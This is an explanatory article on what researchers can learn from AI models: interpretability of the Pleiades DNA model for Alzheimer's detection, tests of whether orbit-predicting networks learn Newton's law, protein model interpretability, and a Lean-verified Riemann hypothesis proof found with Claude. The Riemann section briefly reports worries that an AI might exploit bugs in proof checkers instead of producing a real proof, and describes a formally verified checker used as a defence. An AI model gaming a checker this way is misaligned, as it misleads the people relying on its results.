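Pleiades is a very large neural network that models human DNA and can help detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. In January 2026, Goodfire replaced part of the network with a short, readable formula. Goodfire's researchers concluded that most of the detection depended on the lengths of the DNA fragments in the blood, and built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of length. The company has presented this as the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

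### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release DNA, and some of it reaches the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Enzymes cut it mostly in the exposed stretches between nucleosomes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that the most common fragment is about 167 letters long because about 147 letters wrap around the core of a nucleosome and roughly 20 more are held in place beside it. Half of this DNA typically disappears from the blood within 15 to 30 minutes, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, so a sample mostly contains DNA from cells that died very recently.

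A DNA fragment's sequence shows where in the genome it came from, but its methylation gives a better clue to the type of cell. In methylation, cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs in their DNA, and neurons and white blood cells tag different places. A fragment's length depends on how the cell packed its DNA, which enzymes cut it and how the cell died.

### Pleiades and its Alzheimer's classifier

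Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, built Pleiades in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports training on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Its data included both cell-free fragments and DNA taken from cells, so it could learn where fragments tend to end.

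To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente's researchers ran a person's DNA fragments through Pleiades and kept the last layer's activations for each fragment, a list of numbers called an embedding. They used only regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types that matter in Alzheimer's. A second network combined the embeddings from each region into one list, then combined those lists into one for the person, and used that to predict whether the person had the disease.

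They trained this second network on 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The blood samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, about 370 million per person. But the network had only 81 diagnoses to learn from, so it could easily have picked up a pattern that appeared in this group by chance.

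### Tracing the prediction to fragment length

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire's researchers first trained probes on the embeddings of single fragments. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered less about where in the genome it came from. Length is unsurprisingly easy to predict, because Pleiades receives whole fragments.

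To find out what information the classifier used to predict the disease, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and scored each feature with gradient attribution. This method usually multiplies a feature's activity by how steeply the prediction changes with it, so even a very active feature scores low if changing it barely affects the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on it.

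A feature that detects short fragments may also partly detect low methylation, since Liu and colleagues report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. Researchers could separate the two by trimming a few letters from every fragment, while keeping its methylation the same, and checking whether the prediction changes. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* mentions a related test in which the team removed the dominant signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no scores.

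The researchers also looked at how Pleiades arranges fragments of different lengths. When they reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, the fragments formed a smooth U-shaped curve, ordered by length. They then measured how sharply the curve bends at each point. A bend can help a simple classifier tell lengths apart. If fragments of 160, 167 and 174 letters lie on a straight line, no single flat cut can separate the middle one from both of the others, but if the line bends at 167, one cut can.

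Goodfire describes the curvature inconsistently. The results section places its minimum near 167 letters, while the discussion describes peaks at 147 and 167. Both lengths match known facts about nucleosomes, which suggests that Pleiades learned some real biology. But the match is weak evidence about Alzheimer's, because fragments of about 167 letters are the most common in anyone's blood. A model trained to reproduce fragments would probably represent them in detail even if the disease had no effect on them.

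### Eleven measurements instead of 7 billion parameters

Next, the researchers tried distillation, rebuilding part of the model's ability in a form that people can read. They calculated seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. The measurements included the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core.

They then converted each person's values into ranks across the regions, to reduce differences between batches of samples. For example, suppose short fragments make up 30%, 20% and 10% of the DNA in three regions. If a laboratory's method adds 5 percentage points to each, the ranks don't change.

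Testing 2,478 candidate measurements in 81 people at the 5% level would let about 124 pass by luck, even if none were related to the disease. The researchers therefore drew 100 random samples from the training group, with some people repeated and others left out, and ran the selection on each. They kept the 11 measurements chosen at least 90 times. Measurements of the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core were overrepresented among them.

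A logistic regression combined the measurements:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Here p is the predicted probability of Alzheimer's, each x is a measurement, each w is its weight and b is a constant. For example, if there are two measurements, 0.9 and 0.2, with weights of 3 and −1, and b is −1, the sum is −1 + 2.7 − 0.2 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. A doctor could see how much each measurement contributed.

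The researchers appear to have fitted this formula to the diagnoses, not to Pleiades's predictions. If so, the formula's success shows that fragment length predicts the disease, but not that Pleiades combines lengths the same way.

### Results on 25 other people

The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate group that differed from the first in age, in how they were diagnosed, and possibly in how their blood was handled. For comparison, they ran the same selection procedure on methylation measurements and on estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

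| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Here the AUROC measures how often a patient scores higher than a healthy person. If 13 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 12 did not, there would be 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. An AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ordered about 122 of those pairs correctly, compared with an average of 78 by guessing.

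The interval for fragment length is so wide that the classifier could be almost useless or very good. If the scores of patients and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, and doctors set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it would detect these shares of patients:

| True AUROC | Share of patients detected |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 14% |
| 0.78 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 85% |

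Even at the middle value, the test would be poor for screening. Alzheimer's affects an estimated 5–10% of people over 65 (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*). In a group of 1,000 people at the 10% rate, the test would flag 42 of the 100 with Alzheimer's and 90 of the 900 without it, so fewer than a third of those flagged would have the disease.

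The evidence that length works better than methylation is also limited. If the two scores' errors were independent, the 0.23 difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.16, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. Both classifiers were scored on the same people, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Goodfire doesn't report a confidence interval for the difference. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 when the researchers added the other measurements is too small to distinguish from noise in a group of 25.

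The combined score looks similar to that of the full model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters. *BioByte 146*, from Decoding Bio's newsletter on biology and AI, reports an AUROC of 0.82 for Pleiades on Alzheimer's. The two scores may come from different groups of people, and either could be off by 0.1 or more, so their similarity is only weak evidence that a few measurements can replace the model.

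The researchers also tested the final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), about the same as guessing. They suggest that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. But the classifier could also have failed because the Parkinson's samples came from a different group or laboratory. A better test would process blood from Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people together.

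### Disease or sample handling

Goodfire acknowledges that the classifier could be picking up something about how the data was collected. Fragment length is especially prone to this problem. Liu and colleagues report that it can change with the type of collection tube, the delay before processing and the storage temperature, among other things. When blood sits too long in one common kind of tube, its white blood cells release their own DNA. Eating also affects fragment length. Thirty minutes after healthy people ate, the proportion of short fragments in their blood had risen, and two hours later the trend had reversed. If patients tended to give blood after lunch and healthy volunteers before breakfast, a classifier could appear to detect Alzheimer's when it was really detecting who had eaten recently.

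Converting the measurements to ranks removes only changes that affect all regions equally. In the example with three regions, if DNA from white blood cells raised the share of short fragments in the last region from 10% to 25% and left the others unchanged, that region would move from third place to second. Some of the regions in Goodfire's classifier come from immune cells, so a delay in processing could change their ranks.

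The test on OPTIMA partly answers this objection, because a mistake in how one study handled blood should not help predict diagnoses in another. But a difference common to both studies could still help. To check, researchers could record when each person last ate, how long the blood sat before processing and which type of tube held it, then see whether the classifier still worked among people with similar records.

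The mechanism is also unknown. The 11 measurements come from all four cell types in the study, both neural and immune, and the researchers suggest that damaged regulation of DNA in these cells produces shorter fragments. They also found that some of the informative regions lie within 10,000 letters of genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's. This is weak support, because they had chosen the regions for their relevance to cell types involved in the disease, and genes active in those cells would often be nearby. Goodfire says that laboratory experiments would be needed to establish a mechanism. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is following people over time and collecting blood and brain tissue, which could show whether changes in the brain accompany changes in fragment length.

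### Would an ordinary analysis have found it?

Biologists already knew that fragment length could reveal disease. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 patent on shorter fragments in cancer patients, and describe a later method, DELFI, that detects several cancers from fragment lengths across the genome. Researchers have also measured fragment length in stroke, which affects the brain. In *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, Cui, Du and colleagues (2020) compared 48 recent stroke patients with 20 healthy people.

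A 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, had already reported that Alzheimer's patients have about the same total amount of cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less in fragments of about 166 letters, the usual length, and of about 500. Stancheva and colleagues also wrote, five months before Goodfire's study, that differences in fragmentation might help to diagnose the disease. Goodfire claims that nobody had applied the idea to Alzheimer's systematically. That may be right, since its classifier uses particular regions of the genome and the 2020 result concerned the blood as a whole. But calling fragment length a "novel class" of biomarker for Alzheimer's goes too far.

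An analysis without a foundation model had already found a difference in fragment length. The measurements in Goodfire's classifier don't need Pleiades either, except for the thresholds for short fragments, which correspond to known nucleosome sizes. A researcher could have computed fragment length, methylation and cell type for the 81 people and compared them.

Goodfire's more modest claim is that looking inside the model helps with "hypothesis triage", or choosing which ideas to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible signals and limited laboratory time, and the analysis pointed to length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter more. Whether this was better than an ordinary comparison depends on how well the three kinds of measurement performed within the original 81 people. If length was already clearly ahead, the ordinary comparison would have led to the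 same choice. If all three performed equally well there and only length worked on OPTIMA, then looking inside the model provided useful information that the ordinary comparison did not.

Goodfire also compared fragment length with only two other properties, methylation and cell type. Liu and colleagues describe others that can signal disease, such as the letters at the fragments' ends, which depend on the enzymes that cut them. A fairer test of triage would cover many such properties and several diseases. One team would rank the properties using a model's internals, a second would use standard statistics on the same people, and a third would ask specialists. Tests in new groups of patients would then show whose top choices held up most often.

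The claim to a first major finding in natural science is hard to defend. Biologists had already learned a rule about Nanog binding from BPNet, a much smaller network, and its predictions about motifs held up in edited cells. BPNet was not a foundation model, so Goodfire's work may be the first finding of its kind from one. But the signal is of a known type, was tested on 25 people and has no established mechanism, so it is a promising lead and not yet a major discovery. The work is still one of the clearest examples of researchers deriving a readable rule from a large model's internals and then testing it on new people.

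### Validation since January 2026

Goodfire said in its January study that tests in larger groups were under way, and in its account of the work with Prima Mente it promised another publication after laboratory validation. Neither company appears to have published a larger test by early December 2026. A version of the Pleiades paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, has since appeared as *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*. The abstract of the 2025 preprint reported high accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, while the ICML abstract mentions neither disease and refers only to tasks involving cell-free DNA. The change may reflect a different audience, so it is not evidence that the signal failed.

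If the true AUROC is about 0.78, a study of 160 patients and 160 healthy people would be large enough to settle the matter, narrowing the confidence interval to about 0.73 to 0.83. The researchers would need to fix the 11 measurements and their weights in advance, and take blood from both groups in the same clinics with the same procedure.

The most likely source of such data is SANDBOX, a three-year British study piloting a new way to assess people referred to memory clinics, according to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*. The assessment combines blood tests, including epigenetic markers and the protein p-tau217, with digital tests of thinking and an AI estimate of risk. GEN reported in February 2026 that Pleiades was in use at 15 sites, but NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page lists the Edinburgh site as still in setup, with a start date of September 2026. The study isn't independent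 of Prima Mente, because its chief investigator, Ivan Koychev, is the company's head of clinical translation, according to MediWales, a network for the Welsh health industry.

GEN also reports that Pleiades had an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers such as p-tau217. GEN doesn't define the measure, so the figures can't be compared with Goodfire's AUROC. The increase shows why SANDBOX would need to score fragment length separately. A combination of tests could work very well because of p-tau217 even if fragment length contributed nothing.

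## Protein folding and planetary orbits: does good prediction mean the model has learned the law?

Every attempt to extract knowledge from a model assumes that the model has some. In the Alzheimer's work, nobody knew beforehand what rule Pleiades should contain, so a failure to find one would have been hard to interpret. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because people already know the law. Newton showed that a planet of mass m₁ at a distance r from a star of mass m₂ feels a pull towards the star of

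F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses and could predict where planets would be without knowing about this force. A neural network that predicts orbits well might therefore hold Newton's law, or something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

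The researchers reasoned that if the network used Newton's law, it would need only a few examples to predict forces. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas from a set of variables and operations, scores them on accuracy and simplicity, and keeps modifying the best ones. For example, suppose a network predicts a force of 6 when the masses are 2 and 3 and the distance is 1, and a force of 1.5 with the same masses at a distance of 2. The formula m₁m₂/r² matches both predictions, while m₁m₂/r gives 3 for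 the second.

Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. As a control, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law in all five samples.

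The control had an advantage, however, because it received each test planet's mass directly, while the network had to infer it from two known forces. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the positions reveal the star's mass but usually not the planet's. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ. Not knowing the planet's mass also cannot explain the failure in our own solar system, because there they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was always 1.

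Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. If the network's predictions are poor, the search for a formula may fit different chance patterns in each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law after fine-tuning, but weak evidence that it used a different law for each sample.

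Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what a network might learn instead. They trained networks on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the true ones. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, which doesn't require a completely correct board.

In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly when they were given ten example forces per solar system and had to fill in others. These language models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. All three date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

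### Did the test destroy the knowledge?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. A linear probe on one of its later layers predicted the strength of the force with a correlation of 0.91 on unfamiliar orbits, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network on forces, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

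They also ran symbolic regression on the probe's predictions. The resulting formula added 1/r² to another term involving distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r², so the search recovered only part of the law.

Reading force from activations doesn't prove that the network uses a law of force. Around a given star, the strength of the pull on a planet depends only on distance, so a probe could approximate it well from a detailed representation of position. To test whether the network uses the force, researchers could change the activations so that the probe reads a stronger force, then check whether the next predicted position moves towards the star by the amount Newton's law requires.

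A fine-tuning test can also err in the other direction, by making a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae poorly. A probe on the best of the unchanged networks predicted the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 18%, evidently by teaching the network something new.

### Kepler's network and Newton's network

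Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues' network received positions. Each of the 7,000 bins started as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's position from the list of numbers the released network had learned for it, the best linear fit had an R² of 0.86 (the share of the variation that the fit explains, where 1 is perfect). In this representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances reliably, and it needs those distances to calculate forces.

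They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, then probed it for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

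The network given a long history represented orbits much as Kepler did, while the one given a short history represented forces, as Newton did. The Kepler-like network also predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the network with the poorer representation of force.

A little algebra explains why the short history worked. For a small time step Δt:

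next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. With a step of 0.2 and an acceleration of 1, the last term is 0.04, and the network can get it right only by calculating the acceleration. All the stars in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. This made the network's task almost the same as calculating the force, so its success is less surprising than an R² of 0.999 might make it seem. The method would not work unchanged on Vafa and colleagues' data, where stars have different masses. Two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly an unknown star pulls, so the network would need at least a third.

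In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long history but added physics to the training. One version also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its average squared error over 128 future positions was 0.14, compared with 1.08 without this requirement, although results without it varied widely between training runs.

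They also repeated the force test with fine-tuning. The best version used positions relative to the star and had learned to predict how its own activations would change as a planet moved. It raised the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, so even this network was far from applying Newton's law.

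Christou and colleagues found that more accurate prediction didn't always bring better physics. When they gave a network extra components to handle the relative motion of pairs of bodies, its squared position error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. But the angular momentum of its predicted orbits, which should stay constant, drifted by an average of 0.61, up from 0.45.

### Two laws that predict the same orbit

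Sometimes the data can't reveal the law, however good the network is. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's law with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring, in units where both forces cause an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. A planet that starts there at a speed of 1, moving at right angles to the pull, follows the same circle under both laws, so even a perfect recording of its orbit could not distinguish them.

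A different experiment, in which the planet starts at rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. The planet's initial acceleration is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the spring law, so after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing the law with the closer prediction would be wrong about 25% of the time after one trial, but only about 1.5% of the time after averaging ten trials.

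Vafa and colleagues' data did not have this defect. Their planets followed orbits of many sizes and shapes, which would all have taken the same time to complete under the spring law. The data therefore ruled out the spring law, but predicting a planet's next position did not require the network to represent the force that produced the orbits.

### Networks built to contain a force

Researchers have recovered laws by building part of the physics into the network. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used graph networks, which treat each particle as a point connected to the others. One small network calculates a "message" for each pair of particles. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second small network predicts the particle's acceleration from the sum.

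Forces add up in the same way, so a message can act as a force, but it can do so in a form that people can't read. When Cranmer and colleagues allowed messages of 100 numbers in a two-dimensional simulation of gravity, a linear fit to the true forces had an R² of only 0.004. When they limited each message to two numbers, the R² was 0.993. A force in two dimensions takes two numbers to describe, so the messages had little room for anything else, although they could be rotated or stretched versions of the force.

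They also tried keeping 100 numbers in each message and adding a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero. This worked for gravity, with an R² of 0.990, but failed for electrically charged particles, with an R² of 0.004. Limiting each message to two numbers worked for both, but a researcher studying an unknown force might not know the right limit.

Symbolic regression is also much easier on a network that is already divided into parts. Suppose a law combines two functions and the program would have to try a billion formulas for each. Searching for both together would mean trying 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for each separately would take two billion attempts.

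Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a problem without a known answer. Using simulations of dark matter, they extracted a new formula that predicts how concentrated the matter is in one clump from the properties of its neighbours. The extracted formulas predicted unfamiliar data better than the networks did. The dark matter formula is a better example of learning something new from a network than the rediscovery of gravity, although it summarises a simulation and is not a basic law.

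Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They gave each body one adjustable number and divided the total force on the body by it to get the acceleration, so the number acted as a mass. Symbolic regression on the network's force function found Newton's formula. When they replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the new values nearly matched the known masses, and the predicted orbits were far more accurate than the network's.

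The structure did a great deal of the work. Lemos and colleagues built in the following:

- Force equals mass times acceleration.
- Two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces.
- The total force on a body is the sum of the forces from the others.
- Only relative positions matter.

They also rotated the data at random during training so the network wouldn't favour any direction in space. The network then only had to learn how the force depends on the two masses and the distance. It was trained on accelerations, while Vafa and colleagues' network was given only positions and had to handle new masses in every solar system. The two studies therefore don't conflict. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, and that their method is meant to help scientists with part of the work.

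### Evolutionary statistics in protein language models

Protein folding has no short formula to compare a model with, so researchers disagree about what structure predictors have learned. A model could predict which amino acids touch just by storing which ones tend to mutate together. Or it could represent something closer to the physical causes of folding, such as the tendency of water-repelling amino acids to end up inside the protein.

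The main evidence for stored statistics comes from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, described in Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*. Zhang and colleagues measured how changing the amino acid at one position altered a protein language model's predictions at the others. The strongest effects show which pairs of positions the model links. They concluded that the models mainly look up stored patterns of linked mutations, much as older statistical methods did.

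Mutations become linked because some combinations of amino acids fold badly, so the statistics the models learn reflect the effects of physics in each family of proteins. But a table of those effects doesn't contain the general rule that produced them. A person who extracted the table would learn which positions touch in thousands of proteins and still not know why a new sequence folds as it does.

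Parsan and colleagues then studied ESMFold, a structure predictor that uses the activations of a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They compared its predictions for 17 proteins with structures determined by experiment. The average distance between corresponding atoms was 3.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). This error rose to 15.1 ångströms when they removed the activations of every ESM-2 layer, but was 2.9 when they kept only the last layer. So most of the information ESMFold needs is in one layer of a model trained only on sequences. The large error without ESM-2 doesn't prove that the rest of ESMFold has learned no physics, because it had never trained without those activations and may have malfunctioned.

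They also turned down a single feature, one related to how strongly amino acids repel water, while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The surface area exposed to water grew by 31.5%, but the overall shape changed only moderately. The exposed area also grew when they gave the rest of ESMFold the correct amino acid sequence and altered only the last layer's activations.

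Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a structure predictor uses a physical rule. The change is in the right direction, since amino acids that attract water belong on the surface. But a model could also have learned from examples that proteins with more of these amino acids have larger exposed surfaces. The experiment covered one feature and one protein, and Parsan and colleagues say that simpler methods might produce the same effect. A more direct test for a rule would be to move a water-repelling patch around an invented protein and check whether the predicted fold changes to bury it.

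### Pairs of amino acids in Boltz-2

Newer structure predictors also keep a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids, which is a natural place to look for rules about attraction and contact. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 such lists. Migliorini and colleagues developed PairSAE to study them in Boltz-2. It first summarises how each amino acid takes part in all its pairs, then trains a sparse autoencoder to rebuild both the single lists and the pair lists from the same features:

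ẑ(i, j) = R h(i) + C h(j) + c

Here ẑ(i, j) is the rebuilt list for amino acids i and j, h(i) and h(j) are their active features, R and C are decoders, and c is an offset.

This formula can't represent some simple patterns of contact. Suppose amino acids 1 and 3 touch, and so do 2 and 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 2 doesn't touch 3. An entry that marks contact should be 1 for the first two pairs and 0 for the others, so ẑ(1, 3) + ẑ(2, 4) should be 2 and ẑ(1, 4) + ẑ(2, 3) should be 0. But the formula makes these sums equal, because both contain the same contributions from the same four amino acids. No choice of features can therefore reproduce this pattern. PairSAE can show that an amino acid is of a kind that forms contacts, but not which partner it touches. Rules about attraction mostly concern partners, so PairSAE could miss them even if Boltz-2 had learned them.

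Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Small molecules such as drugs have no evolutionary history, so these predictions must draw on something besides evolution. Migliorini and colleagues found that a simple formula with 291 of the 16,384 features explained about 53% of the variation in Boltz-2's binding predictions. The strongest were mostly the unnamed features that are active on small molecules. These may represent chemical attraction, or they may only reflect which kinds of molecule tended to bind tightly in the training data. Migliorini and colleagues did not test whether changing the features changed the predictions, and they fitted the formula to Boltz-2's predictions, not to laboratory measurements.

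Many of the proteins that Biohub designed with ESMFold2 bound their targets in the laboratory, although evolution never produced them. This is indirect evidence that the model learned general rules, because a model that had only memorised whole protein families should have struggled to design such proteins. But a model that had stored many small patterns could have combined them in new ways, so the designs don't prove that ESMFold2 learned general rules. Cai and colleagues conclude more generally that a model can predict protein structures accurately without having learned the physical and chemical basis of folding.

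### What a person could learn from these models

Someone who studied Liu and colleagues' best predictor would probably learn Kepler's ellipses, which are enough to predict where a planet will be next year. The ellipses would not help with a spacecraft that fires its engine, because they describe a path without the force that shapes it. Before examining a model's internals, a researcher therefore needs to decide which new situations the rule should cover and test the model on them.

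Graph networks give the most readable results, but only to researchers who can guess the general form of the law. For proteins, researchers could reasonably guess a sum of interactions between pairs of amino acids, with each interaction depending on the pair's types and the distance between them. They could train a network with that structure to reproduce a large model's predictions, then run symbolic regression on the pair function it learned. If the network couldn't reproduce the predictions, they would learn that folding, as the large model represents it, depends on more than separate pairs.

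Laboratory experiments would still have to show whether any such formula describes proteins or only the model. The most useful experiments would test cases where evolutionary statistics and the formula give different predictions, such as combinations of amino acids that no natural relative contains. Yuan and Liu's planet released from rest is a similar test for gravity.

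## Proofs and an enzyme system found by AI in 2026: learning from answers alone

Researchers who looked for Newton's law inside a network found it hard to extract, even though they already knew the law. In 2026, AI systems produced several new results as finished proofs or descriptions of something in nature, so nobody had to extract them from inside a network. People can check some of these results thoroughly and still learn little from them.

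Knowing that something is true, knowing why, and being able to reuse the idea are different, as a simple example shows. Adding the odd numbers in order always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A reader could learn this from a trusted source without knowing why it holds. It holds because a square of tiles grows into the next square by adding a border along two sides, and each border needs the next odd number of tiles. Going from 3-by-3 to 4-by-4, for example, takes 7 tiles. Anyone who understands the border can use the idea on other shapes. Growing a cube of 27 blocks into one of 64 takes a shell of 37 blocks, so adding the shells in order gives a cube: 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64.

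### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the pattern of the prime numbers. This pattern depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs where the function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that affect the primes lie on one vertical line.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, without an explanatory paper. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

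Nobody had to read those lines to find out whether the proof was right. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted it beforehand.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
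- The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the whole proof.

People therefore needed to understand only the short statement and could leave the rest to the checkers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers during 2026, which led to worries that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had just finished a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumption.

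### What mathematicians have understood

Mathematicians had an outline of the argument within a day. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into 14 components and explains that it has one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns a sum G(x), which measures how far the primes up to x depart from their expected pattern. For any small ε, the proof combines such sums so that

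G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2)

for values of Y as large as one likes. A zero at horizontal position β adds a wave to the sum, and the wave's height grows like x^β. The vertical line is at β = 1/2. At x = 10¹², x^0.5 is a million and x^0.6 is about 16 million, so a zero at 0.6 would eventually push the sum above the limit. There can therefore be no zeros to the right of the line. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line, so there are none to the left either.

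*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's explanation that the estimate descends from an argument by Stepanov, which settled a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. The basic trick is to count repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every point of some set, the set therefore has at most 10 points, and zeros with more repeats would lower that limit.

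Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because they depend on something like differentiation. The proof instead uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum up to X, or about a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

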